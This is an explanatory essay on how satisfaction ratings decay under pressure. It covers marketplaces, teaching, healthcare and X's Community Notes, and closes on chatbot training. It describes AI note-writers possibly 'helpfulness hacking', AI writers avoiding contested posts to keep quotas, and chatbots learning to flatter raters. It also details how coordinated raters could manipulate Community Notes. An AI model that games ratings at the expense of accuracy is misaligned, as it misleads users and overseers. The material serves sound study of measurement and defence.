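Checking whether the predictions stay accurate would require only the kind of survey answers Meta already collects. When Bakhshi and colleagues set the cut-off for the bonus at 0.76, 80% of the predictions above it were right. They could measure that share again six months after launch, on a random sample of views. The Reels engineers could do the same with their system's 63.2% precision. Meta has published neither measurement.

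Nobody appears to have published a long-run test of whether a survey-based ranking system decays. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence even on the simpler question of whether survey predictions help retention. YouTube is best placed to provide such evidence because it has used predicted survey answers in its ranking since at least 2019. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run holdout experiments for at least 12 months and publish the aggregated results. A year is long enough for users to tire of a new feed and for creators to adapt, although a comparison with a holdout group would still miss part of the effect of creators adapting.

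## What happens to satisfaction scores when jobs and pay depend on them?

Longer-run evidence comes from outside social media. Freelancers, university teachers, hospitals and sales staff have worked under satisfaction scores for many years, and researchers have checked some of those scores against independent evidence.

A satisfaction score can rise without real improvement in three ways. The people giving scores may become lenient because they know a low score will hurt somebody. The people being scored may influence who answers or what they say. They may also change the service so that it pleases people more without helping them more. A feed or a chatbot has no salesperson pleading for a good score, so not all of this applies to it.

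### Marketplace ratings

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 stars on six points, including skills and communication. The worker's average appears on their profile, so a poor score can lose them future jobs. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing platform.

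Better work could explain some of the rise. To find out how much, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of employers' early comments, then applied it to later ones. Over the decade to early 2016, the average star rating rose by 0.90, while the average predicted from the comments rose by 0.29. They attribute the remaining 0.61, about two-thirds of the rise, to lower standards. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study, put that share at 35–45% or more.

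Filippas and colleagues regard their estimate as a minimum, because written comments can become more generous too. But the estimate could also be too high. If a model predicts satisfaction imperfectly from comments, its predictions stay too close to the early average, so part of any real improvement would be counted as leniency.

Private ratings give stronger evidence. The platform began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave the worker four stars or more in public, while employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave a bad public rating. From June 2014 the platform instead asked how likely employers were to recommend the worker, on a scale of 0 to 10. Over the following months these private scores fell, while public ratings of the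 same contracts rose slightly.

In March 2015 the platform began showing each worker's average private score on their profile, which gave the scores consequences. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, but the scores predicted from written comments hardly changed. The gap widened by about 0.13 points on average. In the analysis that Filippas and colleagues prefer, it widened by 0.07 points at once and by about 0.01 more each month.

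Employers were anonymous, so they had little reason to fear retaliation from a particular worker. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to damage a worker's prospects. They also accept that workers may have begun telling employers that the private score now counted, or offering to put things right in return for a better one. The effect was small, and the platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. Still, under either explanation, employers scored workers less candidly within months of the private score starting to count. The same could happen to a held-out measure on a feed if creators or staff learned that something depended on it.

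Filippas and colleagues also model the employer's choice. An employer who has received bad work hides it if

b ≤ c × Δw,

where b is the benefit the employer gets from being honest, Δw is the pay the worker would lose by getting a bad mark instead of a good one, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels, through guilt or through complaints.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all workers do good work 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If every employer marks honestly, a worker whose last mark was good will do good work 76% of the time, and one whose last mark was bad 57% of the time. If no employer ever gives a bad mark, every worker has a good one, so the mark carries no information and an employer can only expect the average success rate of 70%.

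The model explains why ratings settle at an inflated level, but not all of the process that Filippas and colleagues describe in words. They argue that a low mark does more damage as it becomes rarer, which makes employers even less willing to give it. In the model the damage shrinks, because a good mark is worth less when everyone has one. In the example, the gap between a good mark and a bad one falls from 19 percentage points to 13. Their verbal account needs a scale with more than two steps. Four stars was above average in 2007 and clearly below average in 2016, although the label had not changed.

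Inflated ratings can still be useful, because the rare low marks can separate good workers or sellers from bad ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to data from eBay, where the median seller has 100% positive feedback. They found that 25 transactions were enough to tell good sellers from bad ones with over 95% likelihood. This depends on the model being right about why people leave ratings, but the general point is sound. If a reliable worker gets five stars on 90% of contracts and an unreliable one on 70%, then after 25 contracts the reliable worker will have about 2 or 3 lower marks and the unreliable one 7 or 8.

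Raising the maximum score or adding new categories would help only for a time, according to Filippas and colleagues. The US Army instead lets senior officers give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the officers they rate. A marketplace would struggle to impose such a quota because buyers rate sellers one at a time.

### Coached customers

Sales and service staff often meet the customers who will rate them, so they can ask for a good mark. Car manufacturers, for example, have tied bonuses to survey scores, and dealership salespeople have told buyers that anything below the top mark counts as a failure. Staff can also influence scores by deciding who gets a survey, for instance by not recording the email address of someone who has just complained. The evidence for both practices is mostly anecdotal, but a small amount of either can change a score considerably.

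Suppose a branch judged by its Net Promoter Score, the measure that LinkedIn uses, serves 100 customers, all of whom would answer if asked.

| What the staff do | Answer 9–10 | Answer 7–8 | Answer 0–6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey everyone and ask for nothing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Persuade 10 fairly satisfied customers to give a 9 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Fail to survey 10 unhappy customers | 60 | 20 | 10 | 56 |
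| Do both | 70 | 10 | 10 | 67 |

The service is the same in every row. Leaving unhappy customers out of the survey raises the score more than pleading with customers for high scores does, and it is harder to detect because every answer the company receives is sincere.

Some sellers go further and buy their ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found in *The Market for Fake Reviews* that after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, particularly for young products. They conclude that the main buyers of fake reviews are sellers of low-quality products. Sellers choose when to stop, though, and if they tend to stop when they have given up on a product, some of the fall might have happened anyway. But later buyers would be unlikely to leave so many one-star reviews if the earlier praise had been deserved.

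The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied largely prevents this kind of fraud, because only an employer who has completed a contract can leave a rating. Its ratings still inflated, so checking that raters are genuine customers doesn't prevent leniency.

A company can also influence raters just by letting them know that it reads their reviews. Filippas and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting conclusions. Proserpio and Zervas found that once hotels started replying to reviews, they received fewer but longer negative reviews. They suggest that unhappy guests don't want to post a short complaint that the hotel might rebut. Chevalier and colleagues argue that replies attract negative reviews because reviewers see that a complaint has an effect.

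### Student evaluations

Many universities use student evaluations to decide whom to promote. Checking whether the evaluations reflect learning is difficult, because good students may choose good teachers, and teachers who mark generously may get better evaluations. Two studies avoided the first problem by using universities that assigned students to teachers at random.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Each teacher marked one question for all students, so a generous marker could not favour their own class. Students then had to take further mathematics, science and engineering courses whether or not they had liked calculus. Carrell and West could measure how much each calculus teacher's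 students gained in that course and how well the same students did later.

Teachers whose students did well in the calculus exam got better evaluations, but those whose students did well in later courses got worse ones. A teacher's rank in the evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank on calculus results and −0.31 with their rank on later results. The calculus teacher who came last on later results came sixth in the evaluations. Even on the question about how much students had learned, teachers who scored higher had students who did better in calculus and worse afterwards.

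Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. All the teachers saw the exam in advance, so some may have drilled their students on what it would contain. More experienced teachers, whose students did worse in calculus and better later, may have covered more than the exam required. Or students who got a poor calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

The findings call for some caution, because a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised results by only 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or in later courses. The evidence that raising calculus results conflicts with raising later ones is also weaker than the rankings imply. The correlation between teachers' ranks on the two measures was −0.68, but the study's direct estimate implies a correlation of about −0.15, which is not statistically significant. Evaluations were negatively related to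 later results on all six of the questions reported, though on three of them the link was significant only at the 10% level. An earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, describes evaluations merely as poor predictors of later achievement. The safest conclusion is that evaluations gave the university little or no information about lasting learning, and in calculus may have misled it.

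Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2010), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found the same pattern at Bocconi University in Italy. They followed students who entered in 1998 and were randomly assigned to classes with the same syllabus and exam questions. Having the best teacher instead of the worst raised later grades by about 43% of a standard deviation. Evaluations were worse for teachers whose students got better grades in later courses, and better for teachers whose own exams produced high grades. Teachers usually marked their own students' papers, so lenient marking could explain some of the link between grades and evaluations, but it can't easily explain why teachers who improved later results got lower evaluations.

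Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate how pleasant a course was. In their model, a teacher divides time between teaching the subject, which demands effort from students, and rehearsing exam questions, which brings good grades with less effort. Students who don't look ahead prefer the rehearsal. The model predicts that able students, who find effort less unpleasant, will be fairer judges. Evaluations agreed better with later results in classes with more students who had scored highly on the admission test. The published version adds that the weather also affected evaluations.

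Both studies show what a teacher who wanted higher scores would have been rewarded for. They don't show that evaluations got worse after universities began to use them for promotion, because neither compares teaching before and after. The evaluations may have been a poor measure from the start, in which case pressure to raise scores would have made teaching worse. Asking the same students again after the later courses would help show whether they were unable to judge their teaching or had judged it too soon.

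### Patient satisfaction

In the United States, the federal Medicare programme pays hospitals more if they score well on a national survey of patients, and health plans use satisfaction surveys in setting doctors' pay. Doctors have objected that patients may want things that are bad for them. A post on KevinMD (2012), a medical blog, gave two examples of requests a doctor might refuse, habit-forming painkillers for someone with an addiction and scans that expose the patient to radiation for no good reason.

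The questions about pain became the most disputed part of the survey. Critics argued that asking patients about pain control, and paying hospitals according to the answers, encouraged staff to prescribe opioids. In 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare decided to stop counting those answers towards payment, to remove any such pressure. That decision doesn't show that the questions had caused extra prescriptions.

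*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reports the result that critics of satisfaction scores cite most. The study used a national survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years each between 2000 and 2007, and recorded deaths in part of the sample through the end of 2006. The most satisfied patients visited emergency departments less often than the least satisfied, but they were more likely to be admitted to hospital, spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and had a 26% higher risk of death.

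The figure for deaths is the least reliable. Its margin of error runs from 5% to 53%, and the study was observational. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) gives several methodological reasons why the link might be spurious. The physician Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in the MetaFilter thread *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, pointed out that the most satisfied patients had only about 12% more hospital admissions. If too much care had harmed patients, the extra care would probably be easier to see than the extra deaths.

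*Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used 10,157 adults from the same national survey in 2010–2011, found that people in better health were more satisfied. This is evidence against the idea that satisfaction is linked to death because seriously ill people see their doctors more often and come to value them. Like Fenton and colleagues, the paper also found that people who spent more on health care were more satisfied. Satisfied patients therefore seem to receive more care, but the link with death needs better evidence than one observational study.

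Other research links satisfaction to better care. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites a study in which patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports a finding by Tsai and colleagues that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, mostly because patients needed less care afterwards. These are also correlations, and a well-run or wealthy hospital might have both more satisfied patients and better results.

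The findings are easier to reconcile if patients can judge some parts of their care and not others. Patients know whether a nurse explained what to do at home, which can prevent a return to hospital, but they usually can't tell whether a scan or a prescription was necessary. A hospital that improves discharge planning in response to its scores helps its patients, while a doctor who responds by ordering the scan may harm them, even though both could raise scores by the same amount. None of these studies tests whether payment weakened the link between scores and care. Fenton and colleagues used answers from a household survey, which did not determine any hospital's payment.

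### What carries over to a feed or an AI product

Leniency probably carries over least. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products, because a low mark hurts no one they have dealt with. Product ratings on Amazon, for example, are lower and more varied, and have sometimes fallen over time. Someone who taps Dissatisfied below a stranger's video is in a similar position. They also don't see other people's answers, so they can't pick up a local habit of giving full marks. That habit seems to matter in marketplaces, since *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* reports that new reviewers inflate their ratings less than established ones.

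Leniency would also do less damage in a feed. If all viewers became equally generous, the order of the videos would stay the same. The ranking would suffer if viewers were more generous to some creators than to others, such as friends or small creators whose pay they knew was at stake, or if nearly every answer were the top score.

Creators can still influence answers without meeting their viewers. Many already ask for likes, and could as easily ask anyone who sees a survey to tap Satisfied. They can't choose who gets the survey, so they can't use the most effective trick in the table above. The platform's staff can, because they set the survey's timing, waiting periods and eligibility rules. A product team with a satisfaction target is therefore in much the same position as the branch that doesn't survey unhappy customers. It could also exclude unhappy viewers by accident, as Kuaishou may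 have done by not surveying people who immediately swipe past a video.

The third effect, a service that pleases people more than it helps them, can occur without any contact between rater and rated. Students preferred teachers who prepared them for the exam, though nobody had asked them to favour those teachers. A viewer may likewise give a higher mark to a video that makes a subject feel easy than to one that teaches it. This can happen in a feed even if no creator changes anything, because the ranking system will promote the existing videos that get higher marks. A chatbot trained on users' ratings could also learn to please students more than it helps them, for instance by giving them the finished answer.

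Carrell and West's method also suggests how a platform could detect this. The platform would randomly assign users to either a feed ranked by survey predictions or the old feed, as platforms already do with holdback groups. Some weeks later, it would ask both groups a question that neither ranking had used, such as whether they had put anything from the videos into practice. The group that liked its feed more on the day might well report less benefit a month later.

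## Can organised groups fake agreement between opposed sides?

Customers who give a salesperson full marks usually act individually. People who act together can move an average much further, because every extra vote counts. Bridging agreement, meaning approval from opposed sides, should be harder to manipulate, since like-minded people can't supply it by themselves. Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, is the best place to test this because X publishes both the code and the ratings.

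### How Community Notes measures agreement

Volunteer contributors on X write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors need six months' activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join. X shows a note to all users only if raters with different views have found it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same rule. Meta is testing its version in 16 Latin American countries, where it may eventually replace professional fact-checkers.

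The algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. Raters and notes also have positions on a single scale, which the algorithm works out from past ratings, so contributors who rate notes alike get similar positions. The algorithm isn't given anyone's politics, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) reports that the scale typically corresponds to political orientation. If a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their positions is positive and the algorithm predicts a favourable rating. The note's score measures the approval that leniency and position don't explain. A note typically needs a score above 0.40 to appear in public.

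The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on a note's score is five times as heavy as the penalty on its position, so the algorithm attributes approval to position where it can. In an invented example, the overall average rating is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater has a position of either +1 or −1.

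| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | Note's position | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 20 of 20 say helpful | Nobody rates it | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 say helpful | 8 of 10 say helpful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.13 + (1 × 0.65) = 0.98, almost exactly the rating its supporters gave. The position term accounts for most of their approval, so the note stays hidden. Its score would still be 0.13 with ten times as many supporters at +1. Note B's approval comes equally from both sides, so the position term can't account for it, and it goes into the note's score. X would show note B, although note A has the higher average rating.

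### Failures that need no attacker

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, so the true helpfulness of each note was known. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. Real contributors rate only a small fraction of notes, so the researchers also simulated the pattern of ratings on X, with about 92 ratings per note on average. Even with honest, unpolarised raters, the algorithm then left 30–40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The share was more than 40% in most other conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

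The algorithm was better at keeping out unhelpful notes, and rarely published more than 20% of them. But helpful notes are scarce, so even a small share of the unhelpful ones can make up much of what is published. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published fell below the standard. Without polarisation, most of the notes published by mistake fell just short of the standard, and the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have been published.

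The simulated raters followed the algorithm's own formula, which should have made them easy to model. The algorithm did better when everyone rated everything, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from having too few ratings. If so, the measure had this weakness from the start.

X's records show that few proposed notes appear. Of the 1.85 million notes that contributors had proposed by January 2025, X was showing 7.9%, and 88.1% still needed more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. The published share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. These figures are not error rates, because many of the hidden notes didn't deserve to appear. A study that Truong and colleagues cite comes closer to an error rate, finding that users never saw the accurate notes on 74% of the misleading posts that had them.

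Some accurate notes would stay unpublished even with more ratings. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update, and one of these posts drew 4.6 million views. An automated news feed had added the candidates' votes in two batches, 60 seconds apart, and Pratt received 21,870 votes across both, more than either of his main rivals. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim, and that X published none of them, although they had enough ratings. When one side badly wants to believe a claim, its disapproval is enough to block a correction, whether or not anybody organises it.

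The measure may do worst in contested elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 189 posts repeating false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on 13. NewsGuard chose posts that matched claims it had already debunked, so the result applies to well-known election falsehoods and not to X as a whole.

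Agreement can also break down after X publishes a note. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was displayed. Contributors with views similar to the writer's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more hostile. The researchers estimated what would have happened without this shift and concluded that it contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes on health and politics disappeared more often than others, and so did notes on posts by influential authors.

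Some of those notes may have deserved removal, because early raters can miss mistakes. But displaying a note changes who rates it and why, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean quite the same thing before and after display. In effect, a note has to win agreement twice, and the second time its opponents know it is already hurting their side.

Having their notes go unpublished also drives volunteers away. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared notes just above and just below the publication threshold, which should be much alike, and found that having a note published leads people to write more. Truong and colleagues report that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

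### How many hostile raters it takes

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. To exclude such raters, the algorithm drops anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked well while hostile raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they changed the outcomes, so their ratings began to match and the filter stopped removing them. From then on, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The hostile raters shared a motive but had not coordinated.

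Raters who attacked only the notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes. They cut the publication rate for their targets from around 20% to around 1%, while notes leaning the other way appeared as often as before. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, a hostile share as low as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. X could detect such an attack from a sudden fall in one side's published notes, but it would have to know which side each note belonged to, and the algorithm's estimates of that also become unreliable under attack.

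X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts. X says it found a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026), but that report doesn't mention note ratings, and each account would have needed a verified phone number to rate notes. Few groups could wreck the whole system, but someone who cares about a single note wouldn't need to.

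Selvam and colleagues calculated how many coordinated ratings it would take to push a note over the threshold. Their main finding is that a coordinated group can obtain accounts that the algorithm places on opposite sides, so it counts their joint approval as agreement between opponents. The table covers notes less than two weeks old, because X stops updating a note's status after that.

| Note's score before the attack | Share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over 0.40 |
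|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (already judged not helpful) | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The worst notes were safe from manipulation, and notes with many ratings were generally harder to move. The most vulnerable notes were those just short of the threshold, and many of these may not be bad. If the algorithm holds back a large share of helpful notes, as Truong and colleagues' simulations suggest, a group could push through some notes that X should have published anyway. The figure for the lower half is therefore a better guide to the danger than the figure for all notes. A group can use the same weakness to push a published note below the threshold.

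Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for ten accounts' phone numbers at $3 a month each. The estimate leaves out the six months of activity that X requires and the risk that X will notice and suspend the accounts. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be a small fraction of the budget of a political campaign or a company facing an embarrassing correction.

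They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. This is a flaw in the measure itself, since an honest critic could unintentionally help a note they think is wrong.

### What each defence costs

Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the lead author was an intern there. That gives them a reason to play the problem down, but they also know what else X does. Their main caveat is that the calculation covers only the core formula and assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. The live system also looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. Requiring ratings from both sides adds little, because a successful attack already supplies them. The search for similar ratings should matter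 more, since a group that reuses its accounts on many notes leaves a clearer pattern each time. Publication also attracts new raters, who may vote a bad note down again. However, some of the study's simplifications make manipulation look harder than it would be for a well-prepared group.

X has since added a check based on ratings it solicits. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. X now recalculates each note's score from the solicited ratings alone and doesn't show the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. The random surveys that platforms run in their feeds use the same principle. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, a group would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from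 about $30 to about $3,000.

That would deter a prankster, though perhaps not a government. The check can also hold back a note that false agreement has pushed up, but it can't restore an accurate note that hostile raters have pushed down. Much of the evidence from the live system concerns notes that failed to appear or disappeared.

Selvam and colleagues consider several other defences, and each gives up something that Community Notes was meant to offer.

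| Defence | How it hinders a coordinated group | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A higher threshold, or more ratings before display | Each note takes more false ratings | Speed, because helpful notes appear later or not at all |
| Withholding the code and the ratings | The group can't test its plans in advance | Openness, because outsiders can't check the system either |
| Stricter identity checks, or older accounts only | Each account costs more | Access, because some genuine contributors can't join |
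| Puzzles that screen out automated accounts | Each rating takes more effort | Access and speed, because genuine raters also give up |
| Positions on several scales instead of one | Each note may take more false ratings | Clarity, because the algorithm may reward agreement between people who differ only in, say, sense of humour |
| Checks against solicited ratings | The group can't choose which notes X asks it about | No great loss of speed or access, but the check can only block notes |

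False posts do most of their damage early, so notes need to appear quickly. Between 2021 and early 2025, notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most posts had passed their peak. A defence that delayed notes by another day could keep them accurate but mean that hardly anyone sees them.

It is harder to judge whether openness helps, because the public data makes attacks easier to plan but also made both studies possible. Truong and colleagues used X's system because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. Secrecy might make those companies' notes safer, or it might only mean that outsiders don't know how easily groups can manipulate them.

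### Organised rating on the live system

The news site Indicator documented what it thinks may be the first case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked together to remove corrections from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. The group voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. It also submitted notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording. An unusually high proportion of the corrections lost their helpful status.

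Indicator couldn't tell who ran the accounts, and acknowledged that some of the group's objections were right and some of its efforts failed. It is also unclear how many notes disappeared because of the group. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and on posts by influential people are more likely to disappear, so some notes on the prime minister's campaign posts may have disappeared without the group's involvement. Comparing notes on the prime minister's posts with those on other party leaders' posts during the same campaign would give a better estimate of the group's effect.

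These accounts were blocking agreement, which is easier than faking it. A group that wants to hide a note can rate it as ordinary partisans on one side would, because the bridging rule only publishes notes that both sides support. To get a bad note published, the group needs accounts that appear to belong to both sides. The Blaze (2024), a conservative outlet, repeated a Federalist report alleging that staff on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign had asked volunteers to rate the staff's own notes favourably. Elon Musk, who owns X, said the company was looking into it. The claim comes from the campaign's political opponents. If it is true, the volunteers were supplying one-sided approval, which the position term is designed to absorb, as long as their past ratings had placed them on the same side.

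A system that only counts reports, blocks or downvotes lacks this protection. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some users press such buttons far more than others and that people can game them. Suppose a platform demotes any post that receives 50 reports, and 20 ordinary users have reported a post seen by 100,000 people. Thirty members of a hostile group could then get it demoted, although they make up 0.03% of its viewers and all hold the same opinion.

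The platform could count reports only when they come from users who usually disagree with each other. But then supporters of a harassment campaign could protect it by not reporting it, much as raters on one side blocked the corrections in Los Angeles. Asking a random sample of viewers whether a post breaks the rules would be safer, because neither side would have a veto. It would be slower, though, and the first people to see a threat are often its targets.

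X may soon use bridging agreement to promote ordinary posts as well as to decide which notes appear. CJR's *Get Noted* (June 2025) described a test that would highlight posts popular among users who normally disagree. A published note brings its writer little direct reward, but a highlighted post brings an audience and sometimes money, so more people would have a reason to fake agreement. Honest creators would also have a reason to avoid divisive subjects.

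### AI writers rewarded by ratings

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, while people still do all the rating. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on the platform, according to Indicator (2026). The largest belongs to X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 X's Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. The number of notes X shows each day has risen by 86% since it admitted AI writers, which partly relieves the shortage. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had only AI-written notes.

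These programs put far more optimisation pressure on contributors' ratings than human writers did. X limits how many notes a program can submit according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes judged not helpful) / all notes submitted

A program's hit rate is the share of its notes that are shown minus the share judged not helpful. It covers the last 14 days and leaves out notes that few people have rated. A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers have 10.4% of their notes shown and 9.0% judged not helpful, so their hit rate would be 1.4%.

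The Community Writer selects for approval at every stage. A model first predicts which posts will probably receive a published note. Two AI models, one of which X has trained on what people previously found helpful, then write up to three drafts each. From each model's drafts, the program keeps the one that another model predicts contributors will like best. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, the program checks a note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if they look bad, sometimes after only three ratings.

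Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at X, argued in favour of AI writers in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, but they also foresaw several problems with such a system. Their most serious worry is "helpfulness hacking", in which a program learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Bridging does not protect against this, because if a note misleads people on both sides, their agreement is genuine, the solicited ratings match the rest, and no false accounts are involved.

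Miller and colleagues don't settle whether this is happening, because they assess notes by contributors' ratings, speed and views, not by an independent check of accuracy. A 2024 study they cite found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but it was published before X admitted AI writers. Professional fact-checkers could assess a random sample of AI-written notes in the same way. If accuracy had fallen while approval held steady, the ratings would have become a worse measure of accuracy. According to the think tank ISD, readers across the political spectrum appear to trust notes, so an error that both sides accepted could spread widely.

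AI notes also receive less scrutiny. The Community Writer accounts for 41% of proposed notes but only 22% of ratings, so its notes get, on average, about 40% as many ratings as other notes. This is partly because the program deletes failing notes early, which Miller and colleagues say saves volunteers' time. That helps when ratings are scarce, but notes with fewer ratings are generally easier to manipulate, and early deletion gives the first few raters a lot of influence.

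AI writers may also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Neutral wording is mostly a virtue in a correction, and X's own screening model favours notes that address a post's claims without adding opinions. A preference for bland subjects would do more harm. Every rejected or undecided note with enough ratings lowers a program's hit rate, so a developer who wants a larger quota has reason to avoid posts that are likely to split raters, such as the one with the false claim about Los Angeles. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), a developer's account of an AI writer for election rumours, reports that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may go unpublished.

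Li, De and colleagues also feared that AI would produce more notes than volunteers could rate. One of X's experiments supports this concern. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, an AI model drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The notes generally improved with feedback, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X published them less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and a shortage of raters seemed to be a major cause. AI writing therefore uses up the time of the people who catch its mistakes. These people may also become harder to find, because having a note published encourages people to keep contributing, and human writers now compete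 with programs that are usually faster.

To improve AI writers, Li, De and colleagues propose training them against a model that predicts how contributors of many different kinds would rate a note. They warn that a program trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly settle on safe, bland notes, and suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches. Such training would increase the risk of persuasive errors, because a program could try thousands of wordings against simulated raters and find whatever they wrongly approve of, whereas a human writer learns what raters like from a few dozen notes. As a safeguard, Li, De and colleagues suggest giving human raters two AI assistants, one to attack a note's sources and reasoning and one to defend them. That would help most with errors that a rater could recognise once someone pointed them out.

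## Do AI systems learn to win good ratings without giving good service?

Li, De and colleagues propose training note-writing programs on predicted approval, and developers already train chatbots in much the same way, on approval from users or paid raters. A model can gain ratings without giving better service by producing replies that people like but don't benefit from, or by changing what people want or believe so that they become easier to please.

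### How a rating trains a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. The developer has the model write replies to a prompt and scores each reply with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. As in a feed's value function, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

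A thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels one reply as good or bad, and a star rating can do the same if the developer chooses a cut-off. A preference vote records which of two replies someone thinks is better. To turn votes into scores, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength π and sets

chance that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

Training can turn a slight preference into a rule. If a flattering reply has a strength of 11 and a candid one a strength of 9, the flattering reply wins 55% of the votes. A model trained on these strength scores alone would end up flattering everyone, even though the candid reply won 45% of the votes.

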